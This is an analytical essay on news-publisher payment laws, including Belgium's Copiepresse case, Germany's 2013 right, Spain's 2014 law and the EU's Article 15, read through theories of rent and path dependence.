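# Path dependence in laws that make technology companies pay: news publishers, platforms and AI

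## What rent transfers and path dependence are

Many people now reach the news through a search engine or social network, which shows them a headline, a link and often a short extract from the article, known as a snippet. These platforms sell advertising to their users, while news publishers' revenues have fallen sharply over two decades. Since 2013, legislatures in Europe, Australia, Canada and elsewhere have tried a series of schemes to move money to publishers from the platforms, chiefly Google and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram). Some lawmakers now want companies that build AI systems to pay as well.

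Earlier laws or contracts shaped most of these schemes. By the time a legislature made its second attempt, publishers often had a right or a contract to defend, and the platforms knew what they would lose by leaving. Political scientists call such effects path dependence. It is disputed whether payments for news are what economists call rent.

### Rents, and the quarrel over the word

A rent is income above the amount needed to keep a resource in its present use. A taxi driver who would drive for 30,000 a year, but earns 40,000 because the city caps the number of taxis, receives a rent of 10,000. Both market power and law create rents. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) sets out the textbook case, in which a monopolist raises its price. The customers who keep buying lose exactly what the monopolist gains. Other customers buy something else instead, and nobody gains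 what they lose. Economists call this second loss the deadweight loss, and conventionally treat the first as a mere transfer. Gordon Tullock thought this understated the damage, because interest groups also spend resources on winning and defending rents (McKenzie, 2017).

A rent-transfer scheme is a law that moves economic rent from one group to another. Publishers deny that payments for news are rent transfers. They say that platforms profit from articles they neither produce nor pay for, and that no publisher can realistically refuse to deal with the platforms. Regulators in Australia and Britain have largely agreed with the second point. Colangelo's *News publishers, digital platforms, and bargaining codes* summarises their findings and then criticises them. In 2019 the Australian competition regulator concluded that publishers relied so heavily on traffic from Google and Facebook that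 the two companies had become unavoidable trading partners and could dictate the length of a snippet. In 2021 the British competition and communications regulators wrote that both sides gain from the arrangement, but that platforms are "must-have" partners for publishers and no single publisher is essential to a platform. On this view, a payment law brings the price closer to what a balanced negotiation would have produced.

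Colangelo, a professor of law and economics, calls the publishers' case a myth. The International Center for Law & Economics, which promoted the research, has funders on both sides of such questions. Links and snippets may keep some readers from clicking through, but they also help readers find articles they wouldn't have looked for, and only data can show which effect is larger. Colangelo lists five studies, all of which point to more traffic for publishers. One used a dispute that kept Associated Press articles off Google News for seven weeks. Another found that visits to local outlets rose after Google added a strip of local links to its news page. Two studied the closure of Google News in Spain, and the fifth is a 2023 report by economists at Brazil's competition authority. If the traffic is worth more to publishers than what they lose, Colangelo argues, platforms owe them nothing, and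 a law that makes platforms pay is in effect a subsidy to an incumbent industry. Critics who share this view often call such laws link taxes.

The five studies seem to weaken the claim that links and snippets take readers away from publishers, but they provide much less evidence about bargaining power. Suppose that showing news on a platform brings in 100 of extra advertising revenue, of which the platform keeps 80 and the publisher 20. The traffic studies test whether the publisher's share is above zero, while regulators object to the split. Colangelo replies that unequal power does not matter if publishers still benefit, but that is a view about fairness, which traffic data cannot settle. The list is also selective, because it omits two 2023 papers that a footnote cites for the publishers' case, one on Google in Switzerland and one on what Google and Meta owe publishers in the United States.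 Evidence about links also does not carry over to AI summaries that answer the reader's question directly, which Colangelo acknowledges are a threat to publishers.

Whether a payment to a publisher counts as a rent depends on what the competitive price would be. If a platform's market power has pushed the price of news below its competitive level, the platform is already collecting a rent, and what the publisher receives under a payment law is closer to ordinary income. If the competitive price of a snippet is zero, the whole payment is a rent created by the law.

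### How early steps constrain later ones

Path dependence is a process in which early steps make some later options easier and others harder, so that the order of events matters. The usual illustration is the Polya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the red share rises from a half to two-thirds, and so does the chance of drawing red next time. Drawing red from an urn with 50 balls of each colour raises the share only from 50% to about 50.5%. The mix therefore changes a lot at first and then settles at a share that nobody can predict. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, remarks that a hundred runs would probably end in a hundred different mixtures.

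Pierson, a political scientist, asked when politics behaves like the urn. The economist Brian Arthur had already named four conditions under which technology does: high set-up costs, learning through use, gains from doing what others do, and expectations that lead people to back the likely winner. Railway gauge is an example. EH.net's article *Path Dependence* recounts that new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another, and that their owners were later reluctant to convert unless neighbouring railways did too.

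Pierson finds the same conditions in politics and thinks their effects are stronger there. A law binds even people who dislike it, so they cannot switch to an alternative as customers can. Groups that have made the effort to organise tend to stay organised. Officeholders can rewrite the rules in their own favour. Politics has no equivalent of prices to show that a policy is failing, and people tend to fit new facts to beliefs they already hold. Elections also encourage politicians to focus on the short term. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010, meaning the long-term finances of Social Security. Legislators also often make rules hard to undo on purpose, since their rivals may govern next.

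Pierson allows for change, but only within limits until something weakens the forces that hold the path in place. A government can order everyone to switch at once, as the British government did with metric units, though Pierson doubts that this works where switching is expensive. Lock-in means that a policy persists because leaving it has become too expensive, even though few would choose it afresh. People often use both "path dependence" and "lock-in" more loosely. Page (2006) notes in *Path Dependence* that the concept of path dependence has spread to almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns.

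Lock-in need not involve a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that writers on the subject tend to confuse. In all three, an action affects the choices open to people later.

- First-degree path dependence is only that. Leaving the path would cost something, but the path is as good as any other.
- In second-degree path dependence some alternative a₁ turns out to have been better, but nobody could have known it at t₀. People may regret the choice, though they made it sensibly.
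- In third-degree path dependence people knew at t₀ that a₁ had the greater discounted net benefit, a feasible way of getting it existed, and they took a₀ all the same.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the degrees with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. If the two were equally good, VHS's victory is a first-degree case. If Beta proved better only later, it is a second-degree case. If most early buyers preferred Beta but didn't know that the others did too, it is a third-degree case, the only one in which people could have avoided the error. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that Beta was in fact better. They think avoidable errors are rare, because anyone who spots a better product can profit by backing it.

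Pierson's answer is that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) partly concede this. They find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets, but add, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Payment laws are a nonmarket context. A legislature that invents a scheme and later regrets it is probably a case of second-degree path dependence, while one that copies a scheme after its poor results are public is closer to third-degree. Persistence can also be sensible. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, show for emission standards that when every policy change is costly, a far-sighted regulator will avoid some changes and make others smaller.

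### Why a transfer outlives its reasons

Tullock (1975) noted in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that many programmes that look as if they should help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else, yet ending them would cause those people large losses. For example, suppose a city issues a limited number of taxi permits, and each adds 10 a year to its holder's income for as long as the scheme lasts. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent 10 a year is worth 10 / 0.05 = 200, so a permit sells for 200. A buyer who pays that price earns a 5% return, no more than any other investment would pay. If the city then abolishes permits, the buyer loses 200, while the first holder keeps the money from the sale.

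Phasing permits out slowly spares their holders only part of the loss. If the city announces that permits will lapse in ten years, the remaining income is worth about 77, and the holder is immediately 123 poorer. Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, asks who would buy an asset that is certain to depreciate. In Dublin the authorities reduced the loss to established operators by giving them new licences, which they could sell to newcomers. A city can also buy permits back. If a permit costs the public 15 a year, or 300 in present value, the city can pay the holder 200 and still leave the public 100 better off. But the city must pay now and the savings come later, which is awkward for politicians with Stockman's horizon. Sometimes competition from outside the permit system breaks the trap. Permits in New York once reached $1.2 million, according to The Troy Messenger's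 *The unintended consequences of Uber*, and ride-sharing firms have since driven fares down.

The gain can disappear without a sale. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock 1986) gives the example of the state university in South Carolina, whose first graduates profited because degrees were scarce. More students came until a degree paid no better than going straight to work, but closing the university would still have hurt the students enrolled at the time.

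Some news payments fit the trap better than others. Publishers cannot trade them like taxi permits, but an investor who pays more for a newspaper because it is expected to receive 10 a year from a platform is in much the same position as the permit buyer. How much the recipient stands to lose depends heavily on how long people expect the payments to last. A three-year contract at 10 a year is worth about 27, so a publisher who expects nothing beyond it has far less to lose than the holder of a permanent entitlement. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, limits expectations in a similar way if people believe the law will end on that date. A review clause requires an evaluation but leaves the law in force, so it probably limits expectations much less.

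Tullock's account explains why beneficiaries resist repeal, but not why they succeed. The usual explanation is that a scheme creates its own lobby. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, find this seriously incomplete. A lobby strong enough to keep a subsidy could presumably have won it in the first place, so the earlier law would not explain why the subsidy persists. Coate and Morris suggest that the earlier law matters because beneficiaries invest in response to it, which makes them willing to pay more to keep it.

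Their model has one firm, two sectors and two periods. The firm earns π_A in sector A. In sector B it earns π_B(1) if a government policy favours that sector and π_B(0) if not. Each move between sectors costs s. Suppose π_A = 10, π_B(1) = 14, π_B(0) = 6 and s = 3, and the policy costs other citizens 10 in each period that the firm uses it. In period 2 a politician decides whether to have the policy. The politician accepts contributions from the firm but also cares about the country's wealth, and wants 1.25 in contributions for every unit of wealth that the policy destroys.

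| | Firm starts period 2 in A | Firm starts period 2 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profit with the policy | 14 − 3 = 11 | 14 |
| Firm's profit without it | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Most the firm would pay for it | 1 | 7 |
| Wealth the policy destroys | 9 | 3 |
| Contribution the politician wants | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| Result | No policy | Policy |

The firm in B is willing to pay 6 more, which is 2s, because it has already spent 3 on moving in and would have to spend another 3 on moving out. With these numbers, the firm chooses B in period 1 only if the policy exists then. So the policy exists in period 2 if and only if it existed in period 1, even though nothing else about the country differs. If moving were free, whether the policy existed in period 2 would not depend on whether it existed in period 1.

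Coate and Morris note that their result depends on the assumption that only the firm lobbies. In their model, the wasteful policy would not survive if the people who bear its cost also organised. This is a serious limitation for news, where the payers are a few very large companies that can lobby for themselves. These companies are also mostly foreign, and Colangelo suspects that policymakers are especially happy to replace public subsidy with private money when it comes from foreign firms. The link with sunk investment probably still applies to news. The more publishers hire and build because of platform money, the harder they are likely to fight for it.

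### Four ways an institution changes

A scheme that nobody can repeal may still change a good deal. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists Mahoney and Thelen described four ways this happens, following earlier work by Wolfgang Streeck and Thelen. They argue that the kind of change to expect depends on how easily defenders can block change and how much room the rules leave for interpretation.

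| Kind of change | What happens | Example | Where to expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Market institutions gain on state-run ones in China | Weak vetoes, little room for interpretation |
| Layering | Legislators add new rules on top of old ones | Voluntary pensions grow up beside public ones in Europe | Strong vetoes, little room |
| Drift | Old rules stay while circumstances change | Japan's ruling party left parliamentary seats in place as voters moved to the cities | Strong vetoes, much room |
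| Conversion | People put old rules to new uses | New leaders turned the YMCA from a religious mission into a community organisation | Weak vetoes, much room |

Layering new rules onto old ones is common where vetoes are strong, because people who can block a law's repeal often cannot block additions to it. For example, if a publishers' right brings in little money, a legislature can add an arbitrator and leave the right unchanged. Copyright rules that legislators wrote with search engines in mind can also come to cover AI without a change of wording. This happens through drift if nobody acts, or through conversion if a court or a company puts the old words to a new use.

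A course correction is a deliberate repeal, replacement or redesign of a scheme by legislators in response to its results. Legislators can correct course through displacement or layering, but not through drift, because nobody decides on drift.

### Three designs for making platforms pay

The oldest design is a property right called a press publishers' right, or ancillary copyright, which gives news publishers control over online reuse of their publications, separately from the author's copyright. Germany and Spain passed early versions, and the European Union followed in 2019 with a right that lasts two years and does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts. Such a right gives publishers something to license but does not by itself create demand for the licence.

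A bargaining code obliges platforms to negotiate payment with news businesses, backed by an arbitrator or regulator. Australia's 2021 code, which other countries took as their model, relies on final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must normally choose one of the two. If the arbitrator thinks 40 is fair, a publisher that asks for 100 loses to a platform that offers 10, because 10 is nearer to 40. If the publisher had asked for 60, it would have won. This gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers.

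A levy with offsets is a charge on a platform's revenue that falls when the platform signs deals with publishers. The Australian government proposed one in December 2024 that would apply whether or not a platform carries news. Colangelo thinks this shows that the levy isn't really about free-riding, since a company that shows no news can hardly be free-riding on it. A supporter could answer that the levy is meant to fund journalism, but then it is a tax, and the debate should be about whether it is a good tax.

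The theories suggest that these designs would lock in to different degrees. A right with no expiry date comes closest to Tullock's permit. A code works through contracts, which expire. A legislature can change a levy's rate without taking away anyone's property, although publishers may come to depend on the deals the levy encourages.

### How to recognise lock-in

One sign that a scheme has locked itself in is that options the legislature had before it have since disappeared or become more expensive, for instance because a higher law now forbids them or because repeal would mean paying compensation. Long life alone does not show this. Another sign is that the scheme has given some groups a stake in its survival, such as publishers that have hired staff relying on platform money to pay them, or a collecting society, which licenses works for many rightholders and shares out the proceeds. Such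 groups matter most when they did not exist, or had little to defend, before the law.

It is much harder to show that the first choice, rather than some common cause, explains the later ones. Powerful publishers may win a publishers' right in one decade and a bargaining code in the next, even if the right had no influence on the code. Comparing close votes is one way to separate the two explanations, and *Persistence in policy* (Cowen 2023) presents work by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff that does this. Proposals that barely pass and proposals that barely fail start with about the same support, so later differences between them should come mostly from the vote itself.

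Too few news payment laws exist to use that method. Pierson acknowledges that path dependence in general tends to involve many variables and few cases, and recommends looking at the intermediate stages. For payment laws, that means checking whether the lobby existed before the law and what legislators said the earlier scheme stopped them from doing. If countries that never passed a first law took the same later step at about the same time, a common cause is a better explanation than path dependence.

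## The first national publisher rights, 2006 to 2019

News businesses claimed a kind of ownership over news long before any legislature made platforms pay for it. The Associated Press (AP), through which newspapers shared the cost of reporting, sued William Randolph Hearst's rival wire service for taking its news, at one point by bribing an employee of a member paper in Cleveland. Copyright covers the wording of a report but not the facts in it, so in *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918) the US Supreme Court created a "quasi-property" right in fresh or "hot" news, which the AP could use against competitors. The Court reasoned that gathering news takes effort and money. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that knowledge should ordinarily be "free as the air to common use". The ruling mainly helped an incumbent. In the early 1900s only about 30% of American newspapers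 belonged to the AP, leading members could keep out rivals within 120 miles, and memberships sold for large sums, much like Tullock's taxi permits.

### Belgian newspapers win in court, 2006 to 2012

The first European newspapers to challenge Google relied on ordinary copyright. Copiepresse, a society that manages the rights of Belgium's French- and German-language papers, sued in 2006 over two services. Google News showed the headlines and opening lines of articles. Google's search engine kept stored ("cached") copies of pages, which readers could open even after a newspaper had removed an article or begun charging for it.

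In September 2006, after Google did not appear in court, a Brussels judge ordered it to remove Belgian newspapers' articles and photographs from all its sites or pay €1 million for each day of delay. Google then also deleted links to the papers from its search engine, which Jongen (2007) calls retaliation in *Courts Uphold Sentence against Google for Violating the Copyright of Journalists*. In February 2007, after hearing Google's side, the court confirmed the order but cut the penalty to €25,000 a day. The 17 papers later returned to the search engine but stayed out of Google News. Their pages now carried a tag that stops Google from caching them, which *Google resumes linking to Belgian newspaper sites* (Out-Law News) notes had always been available to them.

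The Brussels Court of Appeal sided with the papers in May 2011. *Is Google News legal* (Sookman, 2012) summarises its reasoning. The judges held that a headline and three lines of text were a significant part of an article, so Google needed permission to copy them. They rejected Google's argument that publishers who had not opted out with a tag had given implied permission. They also objected that cached copies gave readers free access to articles the papers charged for.

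Two months later the papers disappeared from Google's search results again, from a Friday to the following Monday. The papers called this retaliation, while Google said the court order obliged it to stop listing them (Melvin, 2011, *Google: Belgian papers to appear in searches again*). The order covered all of Google's sites, so Google's reading was possible, but it was also the one that hurt the papers most. Google restored the listings after Copiepresse signed a waiver of the court's penalties.

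Copiepresse and Google settled in December 2012, while an appeal was before Belgium's highest court. In their joint statement, *Les éditeurs de presse francophones belges et les sociétés d'auteurs ont conclu* (2012), Google agreed to bear the legal costs and each side agreed to promote its services through the other's media. In *Partnering with Belgian news publishers* (2012), Google stressed that it was not paying to include the papers' content. The terms were secret, but Rosati's *Google and Belgian newspaper publishers reach an agreement over Google News* (2012) cited a press report that Google would pay about €5 million, or 2–3% of the papers' turnover. Google may therefore have paid something while avoiding a precedent. AFP's *French-language Belgian papers back on Google after 6 years* (2013) reported that Copiepresse accepted what Google offered because the dispute had reduced the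 papers' visibility and advertising.

The Belgian papers' right to refuse was confirmed on appeal, but they still could not get Google to pay openly for their content. Refusing hurt them more than it hurt Google. Petillion, in *Copiepresse news a Pyrrhic victory*, found infringement a less interesting question than whether publishers deserved compensation and how copyright law should change to provide it.

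### Germany's right and its exceptions

The German parliament passed its answer on 1 March 2013. According to Wolters Kluwer's *VG Media/Google*, a legal commentary, legislators wanted to give publishers control over unlicensed use of their work online, especially by search engines, and a new source of income to offset what they were losing. The CJEU's *VG Media v Google* (2019), a later judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, reprints the provisions, which took effect on 1 August 2013:

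- Publishers of newspapers and magazines have the exclusive right to make their publications, or parts of them, available to the public for commercial purposes.
- The right does not extend to individual words or "very short text excerpts".
- It expires one year after publication.
- Everyone may use the material freely except commercial search engines and commercial services that publish content in a similar way.
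- Authors are entitled to an equitable share of what publishers receive.

Legislators did not define "very short", so it was unclear whether an ordinary search snippet needed a licence. They also did not require search engines to buy one. A company that did not want to pay could show less text, or ask publishers to let it show more for free.

VG Media, a collecting society that also represented private television and radio stations, managed the right for a large group of publishers. In 2015 its managing director estimated Google's annual revenue from search in Germany at €3–5.8 billion and asked for 6% of it, according to *VG Media will 6% von Googles Umsatz* (2015), a post on Leistungsschutzrecht.info, a site that campaigned against the right. That comes to between €180 million and €348 million a year.

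### Two weeks without extracts

VG Media sued Google in June 2014. In response, Google announced on 2 October that it would show longer extracts and pictures only from publishers that opted in and gave up any payment. For the others, it would show only a link and minimal text. *What Do News Aggregators Do?* (Calzada and Gil, 2016), an early draft of a study of Spain and Germany, describes how VG Media's members first refused. Axel Springer, the publisher of *Bild* and *Die Welt* and a leading advocate of the law, told VG Media not to grant free licences for four of its sites, including welt.de. From 23 October, Google displayed those sites without extracts.

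On 5 November Axel Springer gave in and let Google use its extracts for free. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, said traffic from Google News had fallen by almost 80%. The company also reported a 40% fall, which 9to5Google's *German media powerhouse Axel Springer says uncle*, citing Reuters, applies to clicks from Google search, though it is sometimes taken to mean total traffic. Calzada and Gil put search engines' share of visits to German news sites at about 26% on average. If Axel Springer's share was similar, losing 40% of those clicks would have reduced its total visits by about 10%.

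Calzada and Gil tested this by comparing daily visits to ten Axel Springer sites with visits to other German news sites before, during and after the fortnight. They put the loss at 8% of visits in the published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?*. However, they found no statistically significant effect across all the outlets that refused Google's terms. The period was short and the group was small (16 sites in the draft), so they could have missed a modest loss.

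The two weeks also don't show what would have happened if every publisher had refused. Axel Springer's headlines appeared bare beside rivals' headlines with text and pictures, so some readers probably clicked on a competitor instead. Calzada and Gil say their data cannot separate this effect from a general loss of interest in shorter listings. If most of the lost traffic went to rivals, a united industry might have held out, and the mistake was letting each publisher license for free.

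Publishers blamed Google's dominance. Reuters' *Germany's top news publisher Axel Springer bows to Google in news licensing* put Google's share of German search above 90%. In Digiday's *'Abuse of market power'*, Axel Springer's Christoph Keese called Google's response a "cruel example" of such abuse. The regional court in Berlin disagreed in 2016 and found that the arrangement benefited both sides. Some German legal scholars criticised the ruling, arguing that a dominant firm abuses its position when it insists on a free licence, because this defeats the legislature's purpose of giving publishers new income. Others saw no abuse, and one pair of scholars denied that Google was dominant.

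### What the German right earned

VG Media's accounts for 2017 show €30,000 in income from the publishers' right, 0.07% of its €43 million turnover. VG Media wanted at least 6,000 times that income from Google each year. *German support of press publishers' right described as "incomprehensible"* (2018), from CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports the income figure and adds that VG Media had spent millions on legal fees. Publishers could reasonably argue that the lawsuit was an investment, since a win would have brought damages dating back to August 2013.

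Parliament had written the law with Google in mind, but the companies that lost most from it were smaller competitors with far less bargaining power. Google had a free licence, but no other aggregator (a service that gathers links to news from many publishers) received one. GMX, Web.de and T-Online cut back or closed their news services from August 2014 (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021, *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*). An administrative court in Munich let VG Media keep treating Google more favourably while the EU case was pending.

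### Why the law was unenforceable

The Berlin court hearing VG Media's claim for damages thought the claim was at least partly justified. But it doubted whether anyone could rely on the law, because Germany had not sent a draft to the European Commission, and in May 2017 it put the question to the EU court. An EU directive of 1998 required governments to send the Commission drafts of any "technical regulation" so that it could check them for new barriers within the single market. Under the EU court's earlier rulings, nobody can enforce an unnotified rule of this kind against a private party.

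The dispute depended on whether the publishers' right was a technical regulation. A compulsory rule counts as one if it is "specifically aimed" at online services, but not if it affects them only incidentally. On 12 September 2019 the court held that the German right met this test. The provision named commercial search engines, and the German government had acknowledged at the hearing that the bill originally concerned them. The words "services that similarly publish content" could also cover a business working on paper, but the court looked at the provision's main purpose. It concluded that an individual could insist that the law not be applied.

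The law's legal weakness therefore came from its exemption for everyone except search engines and similar services. Legislators had presumably added the exemption to reassure bloggers, companies and ordinary users. A right that bound all commercial users would more likely have counted as a general copyright rule with incidental effects online, but it would also have faced many more opponents.

Sources give different reasons for Germany's failure to notify. IPKat (2017), a copyright blog, attributed it to the approaching 2013 election, which left little time. Wolters Kluwer's commentary states that the German government, the Commission and other member states all thought notification unnecessary. The explanations are compatible, since a government in a hurry is likely to accept a legal view that saves it time. The judges objected to the missing notification and did not reject payment for publishers,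 so Germany remained free to pass the same text again after notifying it.

### Spain removes the free licence

Spain's law of 4 November 2014 closed the gap that Google had used in Germany. It let aggregators show short extracts without asking publishers but obliged them to pay. Publishers could neither refuse the use nor waive the payment. This was a form of statutory licence, in which the law itself grants permission in return for payment. Calzada and Gil explain that a compulsory payment stops publishers from undercutting each other. If each publisher could set its own price, some would offer Google free use to gain an advantage over rivals, and the rest would have to follow.

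AEDE, the Spanish association of daily newspapers, had lobbied for the payment, but AEEPP, an association of periodical publishers, opposed it, as did a coalition of internet businesses. The Spanish competition authority asked for changes to several parts of the bill.

On 11 December 2014 Google announced that it would close the Spanish edition of Google News, and it did so on the 16th, about two weeks before the law took effect. Google said it was closing the service because it carried no advertising and so had no income from which to pay. Several smaller Spanish aggregators also shut down, and the Yahoo and Bing news services followed. AEDE then urged the government to negotiate with Google. Some of its larger members said they would give up the payment, although the law they had sought did not allow them to.

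### What the traffic studies measured

Two teams of economists used the closure to test whether an aggregator brings newspapers more readers than it takes from them.

Calzada and Gil used visit counts for 109 news and aggregator sites in Spain, Germany and France from June 2014 to May 2015. They compared the change in visits to Spanish sites after the closure with the change at French sites over the same period, to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally. Visits to the Spanish sites fell by 8–14% in the published version, and by more at outlets with fewer visits. In the draft, the less visited half of the sites lost 13% and the other half 8%. They also found signs that newspapers' online advertising income fell, and visits by people who typed in a newspaper's address dropped too. Calzada and Gil suggest that an aggregator reminds readers that a newspaper exists, but this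 part of the result is weaker because they had only monthly figures on where visitors came from.

The draft gives a fall in Spanish traffic of 17–20% under one set of assumptions, but the estimate shrinks to 11% once Calzada and Gil allow for a separate change in France between 2014 and 2015. The attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015 sent many French readers to news sites, which made Spanish traffic look worse by comparison.

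Athey, Mobius and Pal used browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data. They paired 2,317 people who had used Google News with people who had not. Unusually, they matched the pairs on what both people read from 7 January 2015, after Google News had closed in Spain. Since neither person then had access to Google News, two people who read the same things probably had similar tastes. Any difference in their reading before the closure would then be the effect of Google News.

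Before the closure, the Google News users read about 20% more news, counting the Google News page itself. The table shows the difference in page views on publishers' own sites.

| Publishers | All pages | Articles | Front pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% more | 29% more | 9% fewer |
| The 20 largest | 2% more (not significant) | 20% more | 14% fewer |
| Smaller ones | 26% more | 45% more | 5% more (not significant) |

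These figures are differences in logarithms, which understate the true percentage when the gap is large. The 45% for articles on smaller sites corresponds to about 56%.

Google News sent readers to large newspapers' articles but away from their front pages, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Athey and colleagues note that front pages bring in a large share of advertising revenue. A big newspaper could therefore lose money to Google News without losing any page views, so its complaint had more substance than total traffic suggests. Small outlets gained readers. The Spanish law in practice helped large newspapers relative to small ones, which may be why the daily newspapers and the other publishers disagreed about it. Whether this shift was bad for journalism depends on whether the small outlets were reporting or copying, which Athey and colleagues did not test.

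Their method has limits that they mostly acknowledge. Users of Microsoft products accounted for less than half of news reading on computers in Spain, and the data do not cover phones. Microsoft, which supported the research, ran a competing news service. The matching also assumes that Google News had no lasting effect on reading habits. If Google News had permanently made its users read more news, the method would match them with people who had always read more, and would understate the effect of Google News.

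Athey and colleagues regard the 11% in Calzada and Gil's draft as almost identical to their own 10%, but the 10% applies only to Google News users and the 11% to all visitors to a site. If Google News users accounted for a fifth of publishers' page views and cut back by a tenth, total page views would fall by only 2%. Part of the gap between the studies may arise because Calzada and Gil count small sites as much as large ones, and part may come from differences between Spain and France unrelated to Google. Both studies give good reason to think that the closure reduced readership, especially for small outlets, but the loss for Spanish publishers as a whole was quite possibly below 8%.

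Neither study measures what the Spanish payment would have brought in if Google had stayed. A fee could have left publishers better off even with less traffic.

### What each legislature could have learned by 2016

The German parliament voted in March 2013, less than three months after the Belgian settlement. In announcing that settlement, Google had named Germany and France as countries considering similar laws and urged publishers everywhere to cooperate instead. French publishers did so on 1 February 2013, dropping their demand for a fee when Google promised a €60 million fund for digital publishing. German legislators thus had some warning that a right to refuse might bring in little money. They could still reasonably think that Google would treat Germany, a far larger market, with more respect than French-speaking Belgium. In the terms of Liebowitz and Margolis, the vote was probably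 a second-degree error, one that looks worse in hindsight than it did at the time.

Spain had less chance to learn from Germany than the order of the two laws suggests. The Spanish law is dated 4 November 2014, one day before Axel Springer gave in to Google's demand for free licences. Spanish legislators could have known of that demand, announced a month earlier, but not of its result. They did have the objections of their own competition authority and of the publishers who opposed the bill.

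By the end of 2015, German publishers had waived their right to payment and given Google free licences, while Google News had left Spain over a payment that publishers could not waive. That year Bo Vesterdorf, a former president of the EU's lower court, argued that neither law was enforceable because neither government had notified the European Commission of it, according to IPKat (2019). Each government could then have notified its text and passed it again. For Germany, this would have meant conceding that the existing law, and with it VG Media's claim for damages since 2013, was invalid. The pending claim may have discouraged the government from correcting the error, though the court papers do not show that it reasoned this way. The right had earned publishers almost nothing, so they had little income from it to defend, but they did have a lawsuit and a collecting society committed to winning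 it.

Publishers concluded instead that single countries had been too small to make Google pay. Google could close its news service in Spain at little cost because the service earned nothing directly and stayed open elsewhere. Closing it across the European Union would be a much more serious step. Publishers turned to the EU after the German and Spanish laws had brought no results (Furgał and Kretschmer, 2024, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Press Publishers' Right*). They had reason to expect a hearing there because the EU's digital commissioner, Günther Oettinger, had said in October 2014 that he was considering a Europe-wide levy.

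The argument fits Spain better than Germany. Germany is the largest economy in the EU, and VG Media estimated that Google earned billions there each year. Google offered to show less text rather than threatening to leave, and Axel Springer found the result intolerable while its rivals accepted Google's terms. A right covering 28 countries would not by itself remove this pressure, because a publisher in any of them could still grant a free licence to gain an advantage over its competitors. When the EU court ruled on the German law in September 2019, EU legislators had already adopted the right that would replace both national schemes.

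## The European publishers' right and the bargaining rules added to it, 2016 to 2026

The European Commission was already revising EU copyright law when publishers asked it for a right of their own. It consulted the public in 2016 and proposed the right that September. Furgał and Kretschmer trace the design to the German law of 2013, which by then had earned publishers almost nothing. Supporters' claims about the stakes grew over time. Publishers at first complained about a single service, Google News, but by August 2018 a journalist at Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, was calling the proposal a question of life or death.

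### The proposal and its critics

The Commission proposed a stronger right than German publishers already had, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments cut the proposal back before adopting it.

| | Germany, 2013 | Commission's proposal, 2016 | EU directive, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Commercial search engines and similar services | Anyone who makes digital use of a press publication | Companies that provide online services |
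| How long the right lasts | 1 year | 20 years | 2 years |
| What stays free | Single words and very short extracts | Ordinary links | Links, single words, very short extracts, and private or non-commercial use by individuals |
| Authors' share | An equitable share | None | An appropriate share |

Furgał and Kretschmer consider these changes small. Most news loses its value within days, so the cut from 20 years to two probably cost publishers little. The exemption for very short extracts matters more, because a search engine can avoid the right by showing less text, as Google had done in Germany.

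Kretschmer and other copyright scholars warned the Commission about this in 2016. They thought platforms might refuse to negotiate and shorten their extracts until they no longer needed a licence. In a 2017 study for the Parliament, Kretschmer and Lionel Bently recommended a legal presumption instead. A newspaper that sues over copied articles may have to prove that it acquired the copyright from each journalist. Under the presumption, the court would assume that it had, so publishers could sue more easily without a new property right. The first member in charge of the bill in Parliament favoured the presumption, but her successor returned to the new right. Civil society groups also opposed the right, fearing it would make it harder to share information online.

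Publishers could answer that Google would not close its news service in 28 countries as readily as it had in Spain. The scholars' alternative also had a weakness, since nobody had shown that a presumption would bring in any money.

The Parliament approved the directive on 26 March 2019 by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions. Just before, it had decided by 317 votes to 312 not to vote on amendments, which included proposals to delete the publishers' right. Several members later said they had voted the wrong way by mistake, which may have changed the result of that earlier vote. Even if the amendments had been put to a vote, deleting the right would have needed a separate majority.

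By 2019 legislators knew how the German and Spanish laws had turned out, so the vote was closer to what Liebowitz and Margolis call a third-degree, or avoidable, error. I would not fully classify it as one, because the argument about scale was reasonable and turned out to be half right. Google did not close its news service across the EU, but it offered publishers a price of zero.

### What Article 15 contains

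Article 15 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market gives publishers two exclusive rights over their press publications. Online services need a publisher's permission to copy a publication and to make it available to the public, and because the rights are exclusive, the publisher can refuse. A right to remuneration is weaker, because its holder can only ask for money and cannot refuse the use.

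The right belongs to publishers established in an EU country, and it covers newspapers, magazines and news sites but not scientific journals. It applies to "information society service providers", a legal term for companies that offer services online, usually for a fee or with advertising. Private individuals can still share articles for non-commercial purposes.

The two years of protection run from the 1 January after publication. An article published at any time in 2026 is therefore protected until the end of 2028, which gives one published on 2 January nearly three years. The right doesn't cover anything first published before 6 June 2019. Authors keep their own copyright and must receive an appropriate share of what online services pay the publisher.

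The directive does not define "very short". Italy later defined an extract as very short if readers still need to consult the whole article. A two-line extract that gives away the news could therefore need a licence, while a longer teaser could be used without one.

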